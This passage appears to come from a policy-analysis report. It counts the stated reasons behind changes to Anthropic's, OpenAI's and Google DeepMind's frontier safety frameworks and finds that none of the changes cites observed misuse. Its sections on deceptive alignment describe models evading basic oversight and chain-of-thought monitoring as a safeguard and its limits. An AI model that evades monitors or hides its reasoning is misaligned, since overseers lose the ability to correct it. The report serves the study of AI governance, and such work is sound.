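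Google DeepMind gave no reason for several changes to the thresholds. It expanded the biosecurity domain to cover all CBRN weapons, a possibility it had raised in version 1.0. It dropped the threshold for experts who develop new biological threats, though it had warned in 2024 that their discoveries could make a very severe attack more likely. The scientists in Anthropic's biology cases resemble those experts, but the cases were not yet public at the time. Google DeepMind also rewrote both thresholds for AI research. The example for the lower one changed from tripling algorithmic progress to doubling the 2020 to 2024 rate of AI progress.

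### Deceptive alignment

Google DeepMind uses "deceptive alignment" for the risk that an AI system deliberately undermines human control. Version 2.0 of its framework has two thresholds for this risk. A model reaches Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the developer cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. It reaches Level 2 when the developer cannot rule this out even while monitoring the model's written reasoning.

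The proposed safeguard at Level 1 is an automated monitor that reads the model's chain of thought. A developer can argue that deployment is safe either because the model is not capable enough to reach Level 1, or because red-teamers have tested the monitor and found that it would catch malicious behaviour. If neither argument holds, the model has reached Level 2, for which Google DeepMind offered no safeguard.

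Monitoring of this kind depends on models revealing their reasoning. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* quotes Helen King, a senior director at the company, comparing the new reasoning models to pupils who have to explain their thinking in an exam. Google DeepMind did not expect monitoring to be enough in the long term. OpenAI later found that Astra's chain of thought reveals less than an earlier model's, which suggests the doubt was justified.

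Google DeepMind took no position on how likely deceptive alignment was, and argued only that the field should prepare for it. This counts as reasoning about threats, as does its explanation for removing the autonomy domain. In a footnote, the company said that the new section covered most of the advanced risk, and that its threat models, which it did not publish, suggested that misuse of an autonomous model would not require heightened deployment safeguards.

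### The manipulation threshold

Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework. Under version 3.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), a model reaches this threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts "over the course of interactions with the model", resulting in additional expected harm on a severe scale. The company called the threshold exploratory and the research behind it nascent.

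Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, wrote that the threshold "builds on and operationalizes research" by the company into how generative AI manipulates people, but they gave no results. Neither the announcement nor the framework mentions an influence operation or an experiment with human participants as grounds for the threshold. The reason fits best under evaluation, because the company pointed to research on how to identify and evaluate manipulation by AI, but it fits only loosely without a test result.

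Google DeepMind could have cited many influence operations, including some that Google's own security team had reported. The threshold's wording suggests one possible reason it didn't, which is that Google DeepMind was concerned with models that influence people directly, through conversation. Most known propagandists used models to write posts and articles, so their audiences never interacted with a model. The influence-for-hire service that Anthropic reported is closer to Google DeepMind's concern, since its personas engaged with real accounts.

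Google DeepMind may therefore have seen the known operations as evidence about a different threat. If so, it could have explained why it was more worried about conversations than about mass-produced posts, the form of manipulation with the longest record.

Google DeepMind recommended only level 2 security for this threshold, reasoning that the harm would develop slowly and that society could defend itself. Under OpenAI's criteria, harm that is slow and has a feasible remedy does not qualify for tracking. Google DeepMind described the risk in much the same way but kept the threshold.

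### Sharper definitions and misalignment in version 3.0

Flynn and colleagues wrote that they had "sharpened" the thresholds to identify the threats that call for the strictest governance, and that the framework addresses risks in proportion to their severity. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for its definition of severe harm. Both explanations are too general to count as reasons.

The new definitions are more precise only in some ways. The threshold for automated AI research became more concrete, since a model must now be able to do the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. But the threshold for accelerating AI research no longer gives a doubling as an example and requires only that progress be substantially faster than "historical rates". The CBRN threshold had referred to mass casualties caused by attackers with few resources. It now covers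 attackers with low to medium resources and is based on expected harm at "severe scale", which version 3.0 does not quantify.

Flynn and colleagues also described an expanded approach to misalignment. Google DeepMind had previously treated AI research as a misuse domain because someone might steal or exploit a powerful model. Version 3.0 added the danger that such a model might act without direction while developers were building it into their own work. For the same reason, it extended safety cases to large internal deployments. Google DeepMind based both changes on reasoning about threats.

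The section on deceptive alignment, however, became weaker. Google DeepMind now described its thresholds for this risk as "illustrative only" and set no criteria for accepting it. Version 2.0 had called automated monitoring an effective mitigation, but version 3.0 called it "one possible mitigation". The company explained that its approach was still new. This counts as reasoning about threats, as does OpenAI's similar statement that its threat models for autonomy were immature.

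### Four versions of the cyber threshold

Google DeepMind changed the cyber thresholds in versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, then kept the wording in version 3.1 (2026).

| Version | Threshold for automated attacks | Threshold for severe attacks | Baseline for severe attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Fully automates opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organisations | Enables an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks | Not stated |
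| 2.0 | Drastically reduces the cost of complete attacks on poorly defended organisations | Significantly assists high-impact attacks, cutting overall costs at least tenfold | AI technology and tools of 2024 |
| 3.0 | None | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | No generative AI |
| 3.1 | None | Same as 3.0 | Same as 3.0 |

Version 2.0 shifted the focus from amateurs to the costs of attacks, which brought more capable attackers into the threat model. Google DeepMind reasoned that a model could help fairly well-resourced groups attack governments and critical infrastructure with fewer resources, and therefore more often. This was consistent with public reports at the time, which showed state hackers using AI mostly to save effort. The company did not cite those reports, so the change counts as reasoning about threats rather than a response to real-world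 misuse.

Version 3.0 made past misuse more relevant in principle. Its baseline is no generative AI, so all the help attackers were already getting from AI in 2024 now counts, whereas the earlier baseline of 2024 technology excluded it. Threat reports can also help estimate how many people attempt an attack, which partly determines expected harm.

The version 2.0 threshold would have been easier to check against a real case because it specified a tenfold reduction in cost. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign. If people would otherwise have done all of that work themselves, Claude cut their labour by a factor of five to ten, and the upper end would reach the tenfold mark. This calculation is rough, because labour is only part of the cost, the baseline should be a group with 2024 tools, and Anthropic's figure is itself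 an estimate.

Under version 3.0, the same person would have to estimate how much severe harm such campaigns add on average, and a campaign with a handful of confirmed intrusions provides little evidence for that estimate. The newer wording has an advantage, because a large saving on attacks that do little damage should not trigger the strictest safeguards. Anthropic reported the campaign seven weeks after Google DeepMind dropped the cost measure. Five months after that report, Google DeepMind left the cyber threshold unchanged.

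### Tracked Capability Levels

Version 3.1 introduced Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which cover harm that is "significant" but not "severe". A model that reaches a TCL needs an assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards, but not the safety case that a CCL requires. In a paragraph added to the September 2025 announcement, Flynn and colleagues wrote that the new levels would help the company spot and evaluate less extreme risks sooner.

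Most documented misuse fits this description, since data extortion, espionage and influence campaigns have done real damage without causing a catastrophe. However, Google DeepMind did not mention any misuse reports, and its choice of domains makes it seem less likely that they influenced the change. It created no tracked level for cyberattacks or manipulation, where most of the evidence of misuse was. The only new level for misuse was for CBRN weapons, and no developer had yet published a case of biological or chemical misuse from its platform. Google DeepMind wrote that it might add levels for other risks as its threat modelling developed.

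The stated aim describes what a tracked level does, but not why the company needed one for CBRN weapons in April 2026, so the change has no stated reason. A more generous reader could count the change as based on reasoning about threats, because Google DeepMind also claimed that significant risks may appear at lower capability levels. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary published on a blog linked to GovAI, welcomes the new levels but notes that the framework does not explain where significant CBRN harm ends and severe harm begins. Without that boundary, it is hard to say which real incidents would be relevant.

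The other new level, Stealth and Situational Awareness, is almost word for word the old Instrumental Reasoning Level 1. It moved from "critical" to the apparently lower category of "tracked", but the earlier threshold was only illustrative. If a model reaches the new one, Google DeepMind must periodically assess the risk of misalignment, including when its own staff use the model. Google DeepMind removed Instrumental Reasoning Level 2. According to the commentary, the new definition is vague, and it is probably unclear which tests would show that a model had reached the level.

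Google DeepMind merged misalignment and machine-learning research into one domain in the same revision. The commentary suggests that this was because the two have similar threat models and need similar safeguards. That is plausible, given what the company wrote about AI research in version 3.0, but its changelog records the merger without giving a reason.

The company also raised its recommended security for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation from level 2 to "Security Level 2+". The added measures, such as dedicated insider-risk teams and round-the-clock incident response, are meant to stop insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Anthropic had moved in the opposite direction in May 2025, when it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 standard covers. Both changes belong on the main list.

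Google DeepMind explained in version 3.1 what the extra measures are for, but not why it was guarding against more kinds of thief or what had made level 2 inadequate. It kept the old rationales for level 2 almost unchanged, including the argument that higher security against cyber misuse would probably hold back innovation too much.

### How incidents can affect the framework

Under versions 3.0 and 3.1, Google DeepMind may consider the "historical incidence and severity of related events" when it judges whether safeguards are adequate. Safeguards must be stronger if people often try to misuse models at a given threshold. They can also be weaker if attempts are rare, which is risky because a low count may only mean that the company is missing attempts.

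Version 3.1 also allows the company to update its risk assessments after incidents in the framework's domains. These provisions concern particular models and their safeguards. For the yearly review of the framework itself, Google DeepMind lists as inputs its record of following the framework, high-quality research, information from industry forums, and evaluation results. The list does not include incidents, although a high-quality study of misuse would count as research.

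Version 3.0 dropped a reference to real-world harm. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind said it might lower its recommended security if a model was no more capable than widely available ones that "have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". Version 3.0 instead compares the model with publicly available models that have weaker security, regardless of any harm they have done. The company did not explain the change.

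### Two studies of real misuse

The earlier of the two studies, *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), covers almost every kind of misuse that reached the news. It collected 191 cases reported between January 2023 and March 2024. The researchers found them with a manual search and a tool that searches social media, blogs and news sites. Two of the researchers independently identified the tactics in each report, then settled their disagreements by discussion.

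Nearly nine in ten cases involved people using a model's ordinary abilities, such as imitating a voice or producing fake images, and most required little technical skill. Only two were real attacks on an AI system itself, rather than demonstrations by researchers. The most common goal was to manipulate opinion (27 per cent), followed by making money from products or services (21 per cent) and fraud (18 per cent). Cyberattacks accounted for about 1 per cent. These percentages are shares of the tactics counted, and one case could involve several tactics.

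Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that press coverage favours visible harm, so their study probably under-represents covert operations. The tiny share for cyberattacks is therefore weak evidence that such attacks were rare. The study is better evidence of how people tried to manipulate opinion. They impersonated politicians, faked images of events and ran false accounts. Only a few cases involved tailored conversations, such as an AI campaign caller that spoke to voters, and the 2025 manipulation threshold is about this rarer kind of interaction.

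*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) draws on far more data. It analyses more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued and which involved actors from over 20 countries. An attempt could be as minor as asking about a publicly known software flaw, so the figure is not a count of attacks.

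The researchers used these records, along with databases of past attacks, to choose seven common types of attack, including phishing, malware and the use of zero-day flaws. They then looked for bottlenecks, the stages that demanded the most time, effort or expertise from attackers, by combining data on past breaches with security experts' estimates of what each stage required. They reasoned that AI would be most dangerous where it made a demanding stage easy. Finally, they chose 50 unpublished hacking challenges that tested the skills needed at those stages.

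An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50 challenges: both trivial ones, four of eight easy ones, four of 28 medium ones and one of 12 hard ones. It had 30 commands for each challenge and often failed because it made simple syntax errors or repeated generic strategies. Its success rate was 40 per cent in operational security, which includes avoiding detection, but only about 6 per cent in exploiting software flaws. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that current AI mainly let attackers work faster and at a larger scale. They also argued that other developers' tests concentrated on exploiting flaws and neglected reconnaissance, evasion and staying hidden in a network.

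Field evidence could improve a framework in this way. Real cases showed which attacks mattered, experts identified the bottlenecks, and the tests measured whether a model removed them. The researchers used the results to design evaluations and advise defenders, but did not propose a new threshold. They cite version 2.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework as the process they follow when developing safeguards, but the framework has never cited their work.

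The framework's writers must have known about this work. Allan Dafoe and Four Flynn, who co-wrote the cyber study, helped lead version 2.0, and Flynn also co-wrote the announcement of version 3.0. Iason Gabriel worked on the study of news reports and contributed to versions 1.0 and 2.0.

The cyber data may have influenced version 2.0, which appeared a month before the study and, like the study, measured severe attacks by their cost. But Google DeepMind had already used lower costs to justify a cyber threshold in May 2024, so the similarity is weak evidence of influence. The company abandoned the cost measure six months after publishing the study.

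### Changes and stated reasons

The three revisions contain nineteen changes on the main list. Google DeepMind gave no reason for eleven of them and justified six by reasoning about threats. It wrote that versions 2.0 and 3.0 reflected experience of implementing the framework, but it described no difficulty that its staff had met, so that experience does not count as a reason for any particular change.

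| Version | Change | Stated reason | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main list** | | | |
| 2.0 | Biosecurity domain and its amateur threshold widened to CBRN weapons | None | No reason given |
| 2.0 | Threshold for experts developing new biological threats dropped | None | No reason given |
| 2.0 | Autonomy domain removed | Mostly covered elsewhere; misuse needs no heightened deployment safeguards | Reasoning about threats |
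| 2.0 | Threshold for automated cyberattacks widened to large cost reductions | Automation would make attacks much cheaper | Reasoning about threats |
| 2.0 | Amateur cyber threshold replaced by one based on cost | Cheaper attacks could become more frequent | Reasoning about threats |
| 2.0 | AI research thresholds rewritten | None | No reason given |
| 2.0 | Deceptive alignment thresholds added | The field should prepare for the possibility | Reasoning about threats |
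| 2.0 | Adoption of protocols may depend on other developers | Safeguards at one company have limited value | Competition, politics or law |
| 3.0 | Manipulation threshold added | Research into mechanisms of manipulation | Evaluation |
| 3.0 | CBRN threshold based on expected harm | General purpose only | No reason given |
| 3.0 | Two cyber thresholds replaced by one based on expected harm | General purpose only | No reason given |
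| 3.0 | AI research thresholds reworded | General purpose only | No reason given |
| 3.0 | AI research treated as a misalignment risk as well as a misuse risk | Models could act without direction during AI development | Reasoning about threats |
| 3.0 | Deceptive alignment thresholds made illustrative | The approach is still new | Reasoning about threats |
| 3.0 | Condition about other developers' adoption dropped | None | No reason given |
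| 3.1 | Tracked level for CBRN weapons added | General purpose only | No reason given |
| 3.1 | Illustrative misalignment thresholds replaced by one tracked level | General purpose only | No reason given |
| 3.1 | Misalignment and AI research domains merged | None | No reason given |
| 3.1 | Security for misuse thresholds extended to insiders and well-resourced non-state groups | General purpose only | No reason given |
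| **Separate list** | | | |
| 2.0 | Security level recommended for each threshold | Stolen weights can be stripped of safeguards; defenders may also benefit from AI | Reasoning about threats |
| 2.0 | Deployment levels replaced by one procedure | All critical capabilities warrant a thorough process | Reasoning about threats |
| 2.0 | Fixed intervals between evaluations dropped | None | No reason given |
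| 3.0 | Safety cases extended to large internal deployments | Internal use can also pose risks | Reasoning about threats |
| 3.0 | Past misuse added as a factor in judging safeguards | None | No reason given |
| 3.0 | Harm record of comparable models no longer considered when lowering security | None | No reason given |
| 3.0 | Option of putting development on hold no longer mentioned | None | No reason given |
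| 3.1 | Risk assessments may be updated after incidents | None | No reason given |
| 3.1 | More detail on risk management and governance | None | No reason given |

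## The count across the three developers and how far to trust it

In twelve revisions, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind made 54 changes to threat models, domains and thresholds. They cited neither observed misuse nor an incident involving their own agents for any of these changes.

| Stated reason | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed misuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
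| Own-agent incidents and other field events | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Evaluation results or the limits of evaluation | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Experience of running the policy | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Competition, politics or law | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Reasoning about threats | 11 | 7 | 6 | 24 |
| No reason given | 8 | 3 | 11 | 22 |
| **Changes on the main list** | **22** | **13** | **19** | **54** |

The categories add up to 58 because four changes have two stated reasons each. For 43 of the 54 changes, the developers either gave no reason or relied only on reasoning about threats. For the other 11, they at least partly cited tests, experience of running the policy, or competitors and governments.

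The separate list, which covers safeguards, governance and testing rules, has 35 changes, including Anthropic's longer evaluation interval. The developers did not cite observed misuse for any of these either, but they cited experience of running the policy for nine of the 35, compared with three of the 54 on the main list. This makes sense, because staff who run a policy for a year learn whether a deadline is workable but not necessarily whether they are worried about the right attackers. But eight of the nine changes were Anthropic's, so the difference may reflect how Anthropic writes changelogs more than a pattern across frameworks in general.

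### Counting under other rules

A zero is only interesting if it doesn't depend on how one counts, so it is worth trying some other rules.

Counting any harmful real-world event, including incidents caused by a developer's own agents, would not change the result for the twelve published revisions. It would change the result only if we added the rewrite that OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026, which Constantin linked to both the Hugging Face attack and the finding about Astra. There would then be 55 changes, one of which had a real-world event among its reasons, but still none that cited misuse by people.

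Counting mentions of misuse monitoring as citations has a larger effect, but how large depends on whether one counts documents or individual changes. All twelve revised frameworks mention misuse or the monitoring of it somewhere, so counting by document would mean that every revision cited misuse. Only three of the individual changes on the main list involve monitoring. In one, OpenAI referred to its investigations of influence operations when it removed persuasion. The other two ended promises to monitor, when Anthropic dropped its commitment on distillation and OpenAI dropped its search for unknown unknowns, so it makes little sense to count them as responses to misuse.

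Minor revisions could also distort the totals. Counting only the whole-number versions (Anthropic's 2.0 and 3.0, OpenAI's 2, and Google DeepMind's 2.0 and 3.0) leaves 41 changes and lowers the share without a stated reason from 41 to 32 per cent, because developers explained their smaller revisions less often.

Relaxing the strict rule that a general purpose does not count as a reason has a bigger effect. Half of the 22 unexplained changes came with some general aim, such as clarity or a better match with the threat model. Counting these aims as reasons leaves 11 unexplained changes. Google DeepMind's unexplained share falls from 11 of 19 to 5 of 19, much closer to the other two companies, so the apparent gap between the developers depends largely on this rule.

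Eight of the changes concern cyberattacks, persuasion or manipulation, the areas with the most public evidence of misuse. The developers did not cite misuse for any of them. Only one, Anthropic's removal of cyber operations from version 3.0, came after the report on the GTG-1002 espionage campaign.

| Count | Changes | Misuse cited | Tests or experience cited | No reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
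| Main list | 54 | 0 | 8 | 22 |
| OpenAI's announced rewrite added | 55 | 0 | 9 | 22 |
| Mentions of misuse monitoring counted as citations | 54 | 3 | 8 | 21 |
| Whole-number versions only | 41 | 0 | 6 | 13 |
| General purposes accepted as reasons | 54 | 0 | 8 | 11 |
| Cyberattacks, persuasion and manipulation only | 8 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Separate list added | 89 | 0 | 18 | 39 |

The count still supports two conclusions. No change cites observed misuse unless a mention counts as a citation. And whichever rule one uses, developers cited test results or experience of running the policy for at most about one change in five. They seldom cited evidence of any kind when they moved a threshold, so they weren't ignoring misuse in favour of other evidence.

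It is much less certain whether developers more often reasoned about threats or gave no reason. Reasoning leads 24 to 22 on the main list but trails 31 to 39 when the separate list is added. A second reader applying the same rules would probably classify a few of the doubtful cases differently, which could change the order on the main list too.

### Four ways to misread the documents

Each of the twelve revisions came within eight months of a published report of serious misuse, but that timing doesn't show that misuse caused the revisions. Developers publish such reports so often that a reader will nearly always find a recent one.

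Three checks help show whether a revision's timing means anything. The first is when work on the change began. Karnofsky started pushing for Anthropic's third policy nine months before the report on GTG-1002, so the campaign can't have started that work. The second is whether the change went in the expected direction. Anthropic removed cyber operations from its policy soon after the report, which would be a strange response to a serious cyberattack. The third is whether developers that had seen much the same evidence made similar changes. OpenAI dropped persuasion in April 2025 and Google DeepMind added manipulation in September, with largely the same influence operations on the public record, so those operations can't by themselves explain both decisions.

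Readers can also easily mistake a mention of misuse for a reason for the revision. One test is whether the developer's argument still stands without the mention. OpenAI linked to its threat report when it removed persuasion from its framework, but its argument that persuasion did not meet its criteria didn't depend on that link.

Other passages fail the same test. OpenAI (2023) began the beta of its Preparedness Framework by saying that "practical experience with iterative deployment" had improved its safety infrastructure, but it did not use that experience to support any threshold. In version 3.1 of its framework, Google DeepMind wrote that insights from monitoring released models help it improve its "tools, training, processes, policies, and response efforts". "Policies" could include the framework itself, but the company gave no example. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI gave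 "coordinated campaigns affecting multiple organizations" as an example for its lowest cyber tier. That sounds a lot like the espionage and extortion cases of 2025, but OpenAI did not name any specific case.

The deletion test can miss the influence of a real case, because someone alarmed by the case can still write an argument that stands without it. It would therefore be a third mistake to assume that the published reasons are the only ones. Without Karnofsky's post on Anthropic's third policy, outsiders would know much less about why the company changed it, and most of the twelve revisions have no similar post. At Google DeepMind, some of the people who worked on the framework had also studied real misuse, and they may have used what they learned without citing it.

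The count therefore shows only that the companies reported no influence of misuse, not that there was none.

There are too few revisions to show whether developers became less open about their reasons, and one more or fewer would change the pattern. The share of changes with no stated reason rose from none of six in 2024 to 12 of 31 (39 per cent) in 2025 and 10 of 17 (59 per cent) in 2026. But the 2024 figure comes from a single document, and Google DeepMind's version 3.1 contributed four of the ten unexplained changes in 2026. At Anthropic, the only company with revisions in all three years, the share rose from none of six to two of three, then fell to six of thirteen.

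The absence of misuse citations in all twelve revisions is also a weak basis for predicting the next one. If each revision independently had a one-in-five chance of citing misuse, there would still be about a 7 per cent chance that none of the twelve did (0.8 to the twelfth power). For the six revisions published since the GTG-1002 report, that chance would be 26 per cent. The evidence is weaker still because five of those six are Anthropic's, so they aren't really independent.

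### Is silence about misuse a fault?

Anthropic gave the best short defence of not citing real-world misuse, though it was explaining the purpose of its policy rather than answering this criticism. Its February 2026 announcement described the policy as an attempt to address risks that are "not present at the time the policy is written" but could emerge quickly. On this view, smaller cases of misuse are of little help in deciding where to set a threshold for catastrophe.

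But Anthropic went on to write that language models were essentially chat interfaces when it published its first policy. It said they could now browse the web, run code and carry out long series of actions, and that each new ability had brought new risks. A risk that was absent in September 2023 could therefore have been present by February 2026. The defence works well for a first version but weakens with every revision, because the company has had more time to see what people do with its models.

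Regulators' advisers have tried to combine the two views. Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which developers can follow to show that they comply with European law. Its safety chapter endorses a precautionary principle. Where data are too poor for a complete assessment, developers should take into account how fast models are improving and people are adopting them. But developers should also consider serious incidents, near misses and monitoring of released models when they decide which risks their models pose. The chapter suggests reviewing historical incident data as one way to gather evidence.

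Misuse reports can show who tries to misuse a model, what they ask for and whether the safeguards stop them. Rodriguez and colleagues used such records at Google to choose which kinds of attack to test. The reports are much weaker evidence about how bad the worst case could be, which is what people who defend leaving misuse out of the frameworks have in mind. A developer could set the severity of a threshold by reasoning and still check its description of the attacker against real cases.

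Another defence is that threat intelligence is sensitive. Others may learn from a detailed description of an attack how to repeat it, or the attackers may learn how the company caught them. This could explain why Anthropic did not mention its biology cases in May 2026, when it was still dealing with the accounts involved. But it cannot explain why Anthropic did not mention GTG-1002, because the company had already published a long report on that campaign and could have cited it without revealing anything new.

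Companies may also worry that citing misuse looks like an admission of fault. The European code states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, apparently in anticipation of this worry. But that statement covers reports to regulators, and a company might still prefer not to connect its own product with an attack in a public changelog.

The strongest complaint is that some changes came with no stated reason. Williams and Freund could only guess why Anthropic removed nuclear, radiological and cyber risks. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* also guesses at why the company merged two domains, and argues that it could better justify the thresholds it chose. Both commentaries come from people who study these frameworks professionally, and if they have to guess, other readers have little chance of checking the decisions. But neither commentary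 calls for evidence of misuse in particular, so they support the case for giving reasons more than the case for citing misuse.

OpenAI's removal of persuasion shows why publishing even a poor reason is useful. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz called OpenAI's argument "entirely unpersuasive". He also reported that o3, one of OpenAI's own models, described it as logically coherent but strategically unconvincing and recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research category, though a chatbot's opinion is weak evidence. Mowshowitz could test the argument against the old threshold because OpenAI had published both. Nobody can test Anthropic's decision on cyber operations in this way.

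The removal arguably did little harm, since Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections. But readers cannot tell whether Anthropic finished investigating the risk, changed its mind or moved the work elsewhere. This silence is hard to defend because the company dropped the risk three months after describing a serious case of it. Silence would be easier to defend for a threshold about weapons nobody has built.

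### What the law requires

Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of Senate Bill 53, a large developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Large developers must also review their frameworks at least once a year and describe any criteria that trigger an update.

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law does not define a material modification. The section also does not specify what a justification must contain, so a sentence saying the change was made for clarity might be enough. A developer may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must keep the unredacted information for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe the character of the redaction and justify it. The section prohibits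 materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. Inventing a justification could therefore be risky, and giving an incomplete one is probably safer.

California's rule that developers must justify changes probably does not extend to the Responsible Scaling Policy or the Preparedness Framework, because Anthropic and OpenAI have written separate frameworks for legal compliance. Google DeepMind does not appear to have done this, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, so its April 2026 revision may fall under that rule. The company added a paragraph about its new tracked levels to an earlier announcement (Google DeepMind, 2025), and a regulator might accept that paragraph as a justification for them. It gave no comparable reason for merging two domains, though a regulator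 might not consider that change material.

The European code requires more, but Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* describes it as voluntary. A developer that signs the code must keep a changelog describing "how and why" it changed its framework, covering every update, material or not. It must also reassess the framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think the framework is no longer adequate.

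Those grounds can include serious incidents and near misses. The incident may involve another company's model if that model is similar to the developer's own. An attack using Claude could therefore require OpenAI or Google to reassess its framework if the attack suggested that the risk from its own models was unacceptable. The developer could still conclude that no change was needed.

The public may never see the resulting explanation. Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, developers give the European AI Office, which oversees these models, unredacted access to each framework update within five business days. They publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Developers also report serious incidents to the office, and if the incident is a serious cybersecurity breach, they do so within five days of learning that their model was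 involved. These reports cover the chain of events and the model's part in it. The office could compare them with the changelogs to see whether an incident led to a change. Outsiders can do the same only when a company publishes both.

The three companies did not cite observed misuse in any of the explanations they published for the twelve revisions. Six came after the Californian section took effect on 1 January 2026, but five of the six were versions of Anthropic's voluntary policy. The first version of OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, from May 2026, was not a revision, but OpenAI has promised to publish justifications for material updates to it.
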